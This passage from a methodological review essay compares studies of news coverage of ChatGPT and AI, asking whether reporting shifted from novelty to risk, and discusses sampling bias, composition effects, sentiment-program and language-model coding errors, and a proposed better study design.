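Both studies also criticise journalists for helping the technology companies. Magalhães and Smit found that coverage repeatedly presented AI's impact as unavoidable, even though its direction was uncertain. In the University of Manchester summary, Magalhães argues that this served the companies' interests and that newspapers should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the technology. Counting positive and negative articles would not reveal this pattern, because both kinds can present AI as unstoppable.

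The study could in principle compare coverage before and after ChatGPT's launch, since 30 of the 40 months it covers came before the launch. But the themes in the university's summary describe the whole period.

### The many meanings of risk

Yadlin and Marciano read 294 English-language items from the three busiest days of ChatGPT's first year to identify the main stories that journalists told about it. In coverage of politics they found two fears. One was that the machine itself might mislead voters with confident but false answers, or even become more intelligent than people. The other was that people such as Vladimir Putin might use chatbots to spread propaganda and manipulate elections. The two fears sometimes appear in the same article, even though a machine too powerful for anyone to control could hardly also be a tool that works well for the wrong people.

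Each of their examples has a code for the day it comes from, so a tally of the codes gives a rough idea of when each concern appeared.

| Subject | 7 February (Google unveils Bard) | 2 May (Hinton's warning) | 16 May (Altman at the US Senate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative workers' intellectual property | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fakery and plagiarism | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lost jobs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
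| Machines equalling or surpassing people | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Threats to humanity or loss of control | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Benefits for health | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Yadlin and Marciano picked these items as illustrations, so the numbers don't measure how common each subject was. The examples do show that journalists were writing about plagiarism, lost jobs and privacy by 7 February 2023, when the main story was a new product. Risk coverage therefore began before the famous warnings of the spring. The most serious fears appear only in the May examples, but so do the hopes for medicine.

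The team found fewer positive descriptions of ChatGPT than negative ones, and the positive ones were less developed. Coverage of health weighed benefits against dangers, while coverage of politics was entirely negative. The researchers did not separate journalists' own words from those of the people they quoted, and many of the bleakest predictions came from quotations. The alarm in these items may therefore partly reflect which people were quoted.

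Paganoni and Becerra tracked coverage of risk over a longer period. They collected 836 articles from 12 English-language newspapers, published between October 2019 and July 2024, and 826 from nine Spanish-language outlets, starting in December 2020. They used a topic model to sort each collection into 20 topics, then read the most representative articles and combined the topics into six broad narratives, such as surveillance and the contest between AI and humans.

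They concluded that the main danger journalists described had changed. In earlier coverage of "big data", the analysis of very large collections of information, journalists worried about privacy and surveillance. The typical example was the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited the personal data of Facebook users. Journalists covering AI still had those worries, but they also worried that AI could fabricate convincing falsehoods and that it could wipe out humanity.

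Worries about work changed too. Journalists had linked big data mainly with new specialist jobs, but they linked AI with layoffs. Automation had once seemed to threaten mostly factory workers, but in 2023 Hollywood's actors and writers were on strike, partly over AI. The share of stories about risk could stay the same despite these changes, for example if 30% of articles were about privacy in 2019 and 30% were about faked videos and lost jobs in 2024.

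The kinds of risk also differed by language. Education and work were more prominent in the Spanish-language collection, while corporate surveillance, policing and the rivalry between the United States and China were more prominent in the English one or appeared only there.

Some critics in these articles argued that AI was much less powerful than people thought. In the *New York Times*, the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote of "the false promise of ChatGPT", and in the *Guardian* the writer Evgeny Morozov argued that AI was neither artificial nor intelligent. A program that scores tone might well put these essays in the same negative group as warnings about extinction, although Chomsky was disputing the abilities that made others afraid.

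### Phases or a changing balance

These studies provide good evidence that novelty and risk appeared together in the coverage rather than in successive phases. Alarm appeared within days of the launch, and several ordinary harms were in the news by early February. The two are also linked, because most of the feared harms require a chatbot that works impressively well. News coverage of AI was already mixed before ChatGPT. Chuan and colleagues sampled American newspaper articles from 2009 to 2018, and a quarter of them discussed both the risks and the benefits of AI. The strict version of the popular account, in which journalists marvelled first and noticed the dangers later, is therefore wrong, at least for the *New York Times* and much of the English-language press.

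Coverage may still have shifted toward risk, because articles can express both wonder and concern about risk while the balance between them changes. To check, researchers could, for example, read 100 articles from December 2022 and 100 from May 2023, and mark each one separately for wonder and for risk.

| What the article contains | December | May |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder only | 50 | 20 |
| Both wonder and risk | 30 | 30 |
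| Risk only | 5 | 30 |
| Neither | 15 | 20 |
| **All articles with wonder** | **80** | **50** |
| **All articles with risk** | **35** | **60** |

Articles that mix wonder and risk are equally common in both months, and a close reader could find striking examples in either, yet risk has overtaken wonder. Finding both in the same article therefore cannot establish that there was no shift. To show that, researchers would need to find that the shares of wonder and risk stayed roughly level.

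Some of the qualitative evidence points to a changing balance. Bareis traces the hype in roughly chronological order, from early amazement and unease, through the strange conversations with Bing and the race between companies, to the talk of apocalypse in the spring. Yadlin and Marciano cite earlier research showing that coverage of biotechnology and nanotechnology moved from novelty towards policy and ethics as the cycle of attention progressed. The title of a 2026 article by Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, *From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism*, suggests a similar movement in Chilean coverage of AI.

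Taiwanese coverage developed differently. In a master's thesis, *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, Kung (2026) analysed 988 articles on generative AI from four news outlets. Kung used systematic sampling, which usually means taking items at a fixed interval, such as every tenth, from a complete list. Journalists wrote about misinformation, privacy and lost jobs, but the main narrative that gradually formed combined optimism about technology with pride in Taiwan's industrial strength, because the country makes many of the chips on which AI depends. One of the four outlets, the *Economic Daily News*, is a business newspaper, which may have made that narrative more prominent.

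If the Taiwanese result is typical of countries with a large stake in the industry, coverage in those countries may often shift from novelty to economic news rather than to risk. Chinese coverage in early 2023 also dwelt on domestic technology companies and their share prices.

A measure of how the balance between positive and negative coverage changed would need to allow for articles that contain both. In *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm*, Kessler, Ponniah and colleagues (2026) developed a promising way to do this, using American coverage of education and media work from November 2022 to October 2023. They read articles from national news outlets and trade publications to work out which frames journalists used. They then had the language model DeepSeek look for positive and negative versions of those frames in each article, and tested how reliable its answers were. An article about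 film-making could count both as a promise of cheaper special effects and as a threat to artists' jobs. Monthly totals of the positive and negative versions would show whether the balance was changing.

### Which days and articles researchers read

Choosing only the busiest days makes coverage look more dramatic than it usually is, because it takes a newsworthy event to make a day that busy. The three days that Yadlin and Marciano chose account for only about 3% of their collection, and Hinton's warning and the Senate hearing were the main stories on two of them. The researchers read 294 of the 479 items from those days and don't explain why they left out the rest.

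This choice of days could even create a false trend. In an invented example, 20% of ChatGPT stories are about risk on ordinary days throughout the year, but the share is 10% on the day of a product launch in February and 60% on the day of a hearing in May. Someone who read only the stories from those two days would conclude that the share about risk had grown sixfold, although it had not changed on ordinary days.

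Yadlin and Marciano chose peak days because they wanted a collection small enough to read in depth, and they argue that peak days bring in outlets from more countries. They weren't trying to measure a trend. Their approach is a reasonable way to discover what stories journalists tell, but it can't show how often journalists tell them. The researchers suggest using a program to look for the same patterns across the whole year.

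The other selection rules cause different problems. Bareis chose articles about chatbots' abilities and interviews with technology leaders, who are likely to make large claims in either direction. Eight of the nine *New York Times* pieces the study cites are from the first five months after the launch, and none is from 2024, so it has little evidence for the second year. Bareis also places the peak of the frenzy at the most dramatic moment, the pause letter in March 2023, whereas counts of stories peaked in February or May.

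Paganoni and Becerra limited each outlet to 100 articles so that no single newspaper would dominate. But they gathered the Spanish articles through the outlets' own search engines, which ranked results by relevance and favoured recent stories about AI and ChatGPT. The English articles came from a database search in October 2023 and a later manual update. The number of articles from each year therefore depends partly on the search method. The researchers compared how common each topic was in the two languages, but not from one year to the next.

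Memorable examples can mislead even an attentive reader. An article in Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented what she calls an "AI panic", a tendency in some reporting to emphasize human extinction over present harms such as discrimination. The article also cites several studies that found negative stories do not dominate AI coverage overall. Both can be true, because a few hundred frightening articles are easy to find even when they are a small share of many thousands.

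Researchers could combine the strengths of close reading and counting by choosing a few days at random from each month and marking wonder and risk separately in each article. In Yadlin and Marciano's collection, two ordinary days a month would produce about 1,100 items. That is too many for their detailed narrative analysis, but a small team could code them. The days from December 2022 would show how coverage began.

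## Why the studies disagree

Kim and Jung (2025) put the popular account in their title, *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*. They examined 56,468 South Korean news articles and concluded that the media had amplified the risks of generative AI, yet the six largest topics in those articles were all about business, technology or the stock market. Other researchers found more language about danger after ChatGPT's launch, no trend in tone, or a slight decline in tone over seven years. The table shows how the studies' methods differed.

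| Study | Search term | Outlets | Dates | Unit | Measure | Comparison | Direction found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | "AI", "ChatGPT", "Machine Learning" | 18 free English-language sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Sentences about AI | Danger frames | Six months before the launch and six after | More danger language |
| Dubèl and colleagues | "ChatGPT" | 17 Dutch outlets | January to October 2023 | Sentences naming ChatGPT | Tone towards ChatGPT | Month by month after the launch | No trend in net tone, more neutral sentences |
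| Jain and Ranganathan | None (outlets' own AI sections) | 10 technology sites | 2006 to July 2024 | Articles | Tone and topics | Three periods, and monthly from August 2022 | Positive and negative wording both up |
| Xian and colleagues | "Large language model" and names of models | 703 English-language outlets | January 2018 to November 2023 | Articles | Topics and tone | Week by week after the launch | Company news peaked in February, regulation in May |
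| Paluch | "Artificial intelligence" | 14 US outlets | 2018 to 2024 | Articles | Tone and language about the future | Seven-year trend, and 30 days either side of releases | Tone slightly more negative, future language more hopeful |
| Chen and colleagues | "ChatGPT" | Chinese media accounts and about 1,500 English-language outlets | November 2022 to November 2023 | Posts and articles | Volume and topics | Day by day, for volume only | Early peak in February |
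| Kim and Jung | "Generative AI" | 115 Korean outlets | January 2023 to June 2024 | Sentences | Topics | News and readers' comments | Business leads in the news, negative themes in the comments |

### Findings that only seem to conflict

The rise in danger language that Ryazanov and colleagues found can be consistent with the flat tone in the Dutch press. Suppose a newspaper mentioned danger in 20% of its AI stories until November 2022 and in 40% from December onwards. Comparing coverage before and after ChatGPT's launch would show that the share had doubled, while a monthly series starting in January 2023 would show no trend.

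The two teams also studied different subjects, AI in general and ChatGPT in particular. At 15 of the 18 sites that Ryazanov and colleagues searched, between a quarter and a half of the articles published after the launch didn't mention ChatGPT.

The choice of measure alone can reverse the trend a study finds. Paluch found opposite trends for tone and for language about the future in the same articles, outlets and years.

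The studies of tone come closer to contradicting each other. Neutral wording became less common at the technology sites but more common in the Dutch press. The two kinds of outlet may have behaved differently, but the difference may also reflect method, since the Dutch team scored only sentences that named ChatGPT.

Even similar programs can give percentages that mean different things. Jain and Ranganathan used one version of a tone program, and Xian and colleagues used another. Suppose the program estimates that an article is 35% positive, 45% neutral and 20% negative. Xian and colleagues gave each article a single label, so this one would presumably count as neutral. Jain and Ranganathan averaged the percentages themselves, so the same article would add to all three categories. A hundred such articles would be 100% neutral by Xian and colleagues' method and 45% neutral by Jain and Ranganathan's.

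The two studies hardest to reconcile are Jain and Ranganathan's and Paluch's, because both scored whole articles about AI over several of the same years. If positive and negative wording rose by similar amounts at the technology sites, net tone there stayed flat while it fell at Paluch's outlets. However, Paluch's decline is so small that the large monthly swings at the technology sites could easily hide a similar one. Paluch's study also left out opinion pieces and drew 48% of its articles from right-leaning outlets.

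The business topics in the Korean study are weaker evidence against a shift to risk than they seem. Kim and Jung split the articles into about 1.8 million sentences, and the six largest topics together account for less than 12% of them, so risk could be common in the rest. The contrast with readers' comments is also uncertain, because the researchers used only the ten comments on each article with the highest number of likes minus dislikes. Angry comments may rank high on that measure even if most readers are calm.

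### How a changed mix raises the risk share

Suppose that 10% of stories about AI products and 60% of stories about AI policy have a risk frame. If coverage is 70% product stories and 30% policy stories, the overall risk share is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. If the mix reverses to 30% product and 70% policy, the overall share rises to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45%. The overall share nearly doubles even though each kind of story is as likely to have a risk frame as before.

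This is the same composition effect, but with topics instead of outlets. A starting mix dominated by product stories is realistic. The Reuters Institute reports that in its 2018 research on British coverage, led by J. Scott Brennen, nearly 60% of AI articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A year of hearings and new laws would reduce the proportion of product stories even if reporters covered every product launch as before.

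Researchers can separate the effect of the mix from changes within each topic by splitting the total change into two parts:

change in risk share = mix part + within-topic part

- For the **mix part**, multiply the change in each topic's share of coverage by that topic's average risk rate over the two periods, and add up the results.
- For the **within-topic part**, multiply the change in each topic's risk rate by its average share of coverage, and add up the results.

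In the example, product stories lose 40 percentage points of coverage and policy stories gain 40. The mix part is therefore −40 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.60 = 20 points, which is the whole increase. The risk rates don't change, so the within-topic part is zero. Using averages over the two periods makes the parts add up exactly. Using the starting figures alone would leave a remainder whenever both the mix and the rates changed.

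The two parts can also have opposite effects. For example, the mix could reverse as before while the risk rate falls from 10% to 5% for product stories and from 60% to 50% for policy stories.

| | First period | Second period | Mix part | Within-topic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product stories | 70% of coverage, 10% risk | 30% of coverage, 5% risk | −40 × 0.075 = −3 | −5 × 0.5 = −2.5 |
| Policy stories | 30% of coverage, 60% risk | 70% of coverage, 50% risk | 40 × 0.55 = +22 | −10 × 0.5 = −5 |
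| **All stories** | **25% risk** | **36.5% risk** | **+19** | **−7.5** |

The overall risk share rises by 11.5 points even though journalists have become less likely to stress risk in both kinds of story.

The popular account is correct if it is only about what newspapers published, because someone who read the newspaper every day did see more about risk. If it means that journalists grew more suspicious of the technology, only the within-topic part counts as evidence.

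The split also depends on how researchers define the topics. Xian and colleagues define their regulation and security topic as the "risks, ethical issues, and policies of AI". If such a topic grows because journalists write more about danger, the calculation will count that growth as a change in the mix of topics. Topics work best here when they describe a story's subject, such as schools or company earnings, and not whether the story stresses harm.

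No study in the table reports risk rates within topics for two or more periods, so nobody can yet do this calculation for risk from the published figures. Two come close for tone:

- Xian and colleagues charted the weekly number of articles on every topic, and the weekly average tone of the four largest. Those four cover about two-thirds of the articles they kept, and each article has only one topic, which makes the arithmetic simple.
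- Jain and Ranganathan charted both the popularity and the tone of several topics, and their data are public. Someone would first have to fit a single topic model to all the years, in place of the separate one for each period.

Paluch says changes in the mix of outlets and topics may have caused the trends, and recommends coding articles by subject to test this. That work could start with the thesis's public data.

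### Negative words and risk frames

Even a perfect split doesn't help if the program measures the wrong thing. Ryazanov and colleagues quote a sentence about Google's chief executive declaring a "code red" over the threat ChatGPT posed to the company's search business. The word "threat" is negative, but the danger is only to Google's profits.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook risk coverage because its wording is neutral. Xian and colleagues list a *Times of India* headline, "Samsung bans use of ChatGPT and other AI tools for employees". The headline is neutral, but the story is risk coverage if it is about employees leaking company secrets to a chatbot.

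Programs trained on tweets also have trouble with news because articles are much longer. The program that Jain and Ranganathan used can read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so they cut each article into pieces and averaged the scores. An article with strong praise in one half and alarm in the other would get about the same average as one that mixes mild praise and mild criticism throughout.

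*How Not to* (Kayser-Bril, 2024) describes why AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, failed when it tried to find risk frames with a language model that can follow instructions. The team wanted to know, among other things, whether coverage had changed much since ChatGPT appeared. They downloaded more than 30,000 articles from 2013 to 2023 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "algorithm", from nine European outlets publishing in English, Spanish or French. They planned to have GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, separate articles about AI's proven abilities and risks from articles about a future superhuman AI.

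The team labelled 150 random articles by hand to guide the model, and found even this difficult because some articles described the end of humanity and then explained that it was unlikely. They added categories for the AI industry, legislation, work and language that treats AI as human, but with each addition the model made more mistakes on the original two. They also couldn't work out why the model chose some labels, even when it highlighted the sentences that mattered most. Kayser-Bril calls the labels "fairly accurate" but not accurate enough to support conclusions, and gives no error rates.

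The small number of hand-labelled articles may have been as much of a problem as the model. The 150 articles were spread over eleven years, or about 14 a year, and a category that applied to one article in ten would have had only about 15 examples. Kayser-Bril suggests that shorter passages might have been easier for both people and machines to label, and doesn't blame language models as such.

*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the missing error rates, though for coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. The researchers collected 3,314 American articles and developed seven frames, such as public health failure and human-interest stories. Two of them coded 100 articles for all seven frames, discussed their disagreements and recoded the articles. The team then compared the labels from six programs with one researcher's final labels.

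| Coder | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, first round | 86% | 0.57 |
| Two people, second round | 95% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87% | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 81% | 0.46 |
| DeBERTa | 86% | 0.45 |
| BERT | 85% | 0.41 |
| Naïve Bayes (counts words) | 83% | 0.28 |

The agreement column overstates how well the programs performed. On average, each frame appeared in only 20% of the articles, so a program that never found a frame would have been right 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by giving such a program a score of zero. By that measure, the word-counting program did little better, despite its 83% agreement.

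Performance also depended heavily on the frame. Claude scored 0.95 on a frame about racial disparities and the stigma of the name "monkeypox", but only 0.42 on a frame about preparedness and how strongly to respond. The two people had also struggled with the second frame at first, scoring 0.48. A frame such as "AI is dangerous" probably resembles the harder one, because an article can convey it without using any particular word. Stronger models have since replaced those tested and may do better, but using them won't settle what counts as a risk frame when the people who wrote the definition still disagree about it.

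### When errors create a trend

Errors matter less for measuring change if they stay constant. The share of stories that a program labels as risk is

measured share = hit rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

The hit rate is the proportion of risk stories that the program finds, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of other stories that it wrongly labels as risk. Suppose the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. If the true share of risk stories doubles from 20% to 40%, the measured share rises only from 32% to 44%, so the program understates the shift but gets its direction right.

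If the true share stays at 20% while the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 20%, the measured share climbs from 24% to 32% solely because of the extra false alarms. This could easily have happened in 2023 with a program that treats "safety" as a sign of danger, because "AI safety" began to appear in the names of summits and institutes. Kunjar and colleagues found that the open models in particular tended to detect frames that weren't there.

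Anyone who knows the detection rate and false-alarm rate for a period can correct its measured share by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing the result by the difference between the two rates. For example, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, a measured share of 32% becomes (32 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 20%. But this requires hand-labelled articles from the same period.

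### What gets into a collection

Which articles researchers study depends largely on which ones they can easily access. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded seven of the 25 sites on their original list because those sites required a subscription. Jain and Ranganathan kept ten of the 50 technology sites they considered, partly because a program had to be able to extract the articles. The sites they dropped included *MIT Technology Review* and *Ars Technica*. Xian and colleagues could search only the databases their university subscribed to, and 60% of their articles from national American outlets came from the *Wall Street Journal*. If subscription newspapers cover AI more critically than free sites do, studies could reach different conclusions just because they sampled different outlets.

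Search engines and archives also bias comparisons over time. If Google favours recent pages, the missing older articles distort the share of risk stories only if they differ from the articles that remain. For example, Google might keep showing an old essay that predicted disaster but not the routine product news from the same week. Google's results also vary by region, and Ryazanov and colleagues ran all their searches from the United States.

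Paid archives are not necessarily more reliable. Kayser-Bril found duplicates, unrelated articles and faulty files in LexisNexis, a large commercial database. Dubèl and colleagues combined two databases, but one held so few articles from two news websites that they had to collect more directly from those sites.

Duplicates are also common because news agencies sell the same article to many outlets. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 copies and near-copies, almost a third of what they had retrieved, though some were there only because their searches overlapped. Removing copies can change the result substantially. Suppose outlets publish 60 different stories in a week, 12 of them about risk, and one of those 12 is an agency report that appears in 41 outlets. Counting each story once describes what journalists wrote and gives a risk share of 20% (12 of 60), while counting every copy is closer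 to what readers encountered and gives 52% (52 of 100).

Most of the evidence also comes from English-language outlets. Kayser-Bril notes that a scandal over an algorithm in one European Union country rarely makes headlines in another, whereas stories from Britain and the United States are well covered on the continent. An English-language collection would therefore include Sam Altman's widely reported testimony to Congress, but few of the local cases of harm that a Spanish or French reader might remember. When English-language studies agree, it may be partly because they include the same outlets.

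### A better test

A study that avoided most of these problems would follow a fixed panel of perhaps 24 outlets in several languages, from January 2021 to November 2024. It would include subscription newspapers and only use outlets whose complete archives for that period were available. It would weight outlets equally, so that one publishing ten times as much in 2023 could not change the average through volume alone.

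The researchers would search for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "ChatGPT", "generative AI" and "large language model". They would record which terms each article contained and report the results for each term, to show whether a change in vocabulary explains any trend.

Coders need to ask about novelty and risk separately because one story can contain both. Graves-Sandriman's (2026) *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* offers a starting point, with separate categories for newness, evaluation, how the news explains a technology, and what using it is like. Coders would record whether an article presents AI as new or surprising, whether it describes a harm, and which of these, if either, is its main point. The last answer would directly test whether coverage shifted from novelty to risk, and the first two would show whether the result depends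 on counting only an article's main point.

Measuring the share of stories about risk each week would distinguish a burst from a lasting change, but the estimates would be least precise in the early weeks, when there were few stories. If the true share is 20%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points in a week with 300 stories and about 11 in a week with 50. Researchers should therefore code every story from December 2022 and sample randomly only from busier months.

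They would also code at least one other technology in the same outlets and weeks, to detect changes in how journalists cover technology generally. Gene editing is a possible choice, but regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023, which may have changed its coverage, so it would be safer to include a second technology as well. Comparing ChatGPT with an older technology at the same age, for instance in the sixth month after each became news, would show whether novelty faded unusually fast for ChatGPT. Big data could serve for this comparison, since Graves-Sandriman applied the same four categories to British coverage of big data and of generative AI, and found frames such as "revolutionary" in both.

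A language model could label most of the articles, as long as people checked its work in every period. A random sample of 150 articles per quarter would be too small for this check. If 20% of the articles were about risk, the sample would contain only about 30 risk stories, and an estimate that the model correctly labels 80% of risk stories could be off by 14 points in either direction. It would be more efficient to oversample articles the model had labelled as risk, then weight the results to correct for this. Two people would label each sampled article independently, with dates and product names hidden where possible, so that knowing a story came from May 2023 couldn't influence them to code it as alarmed.
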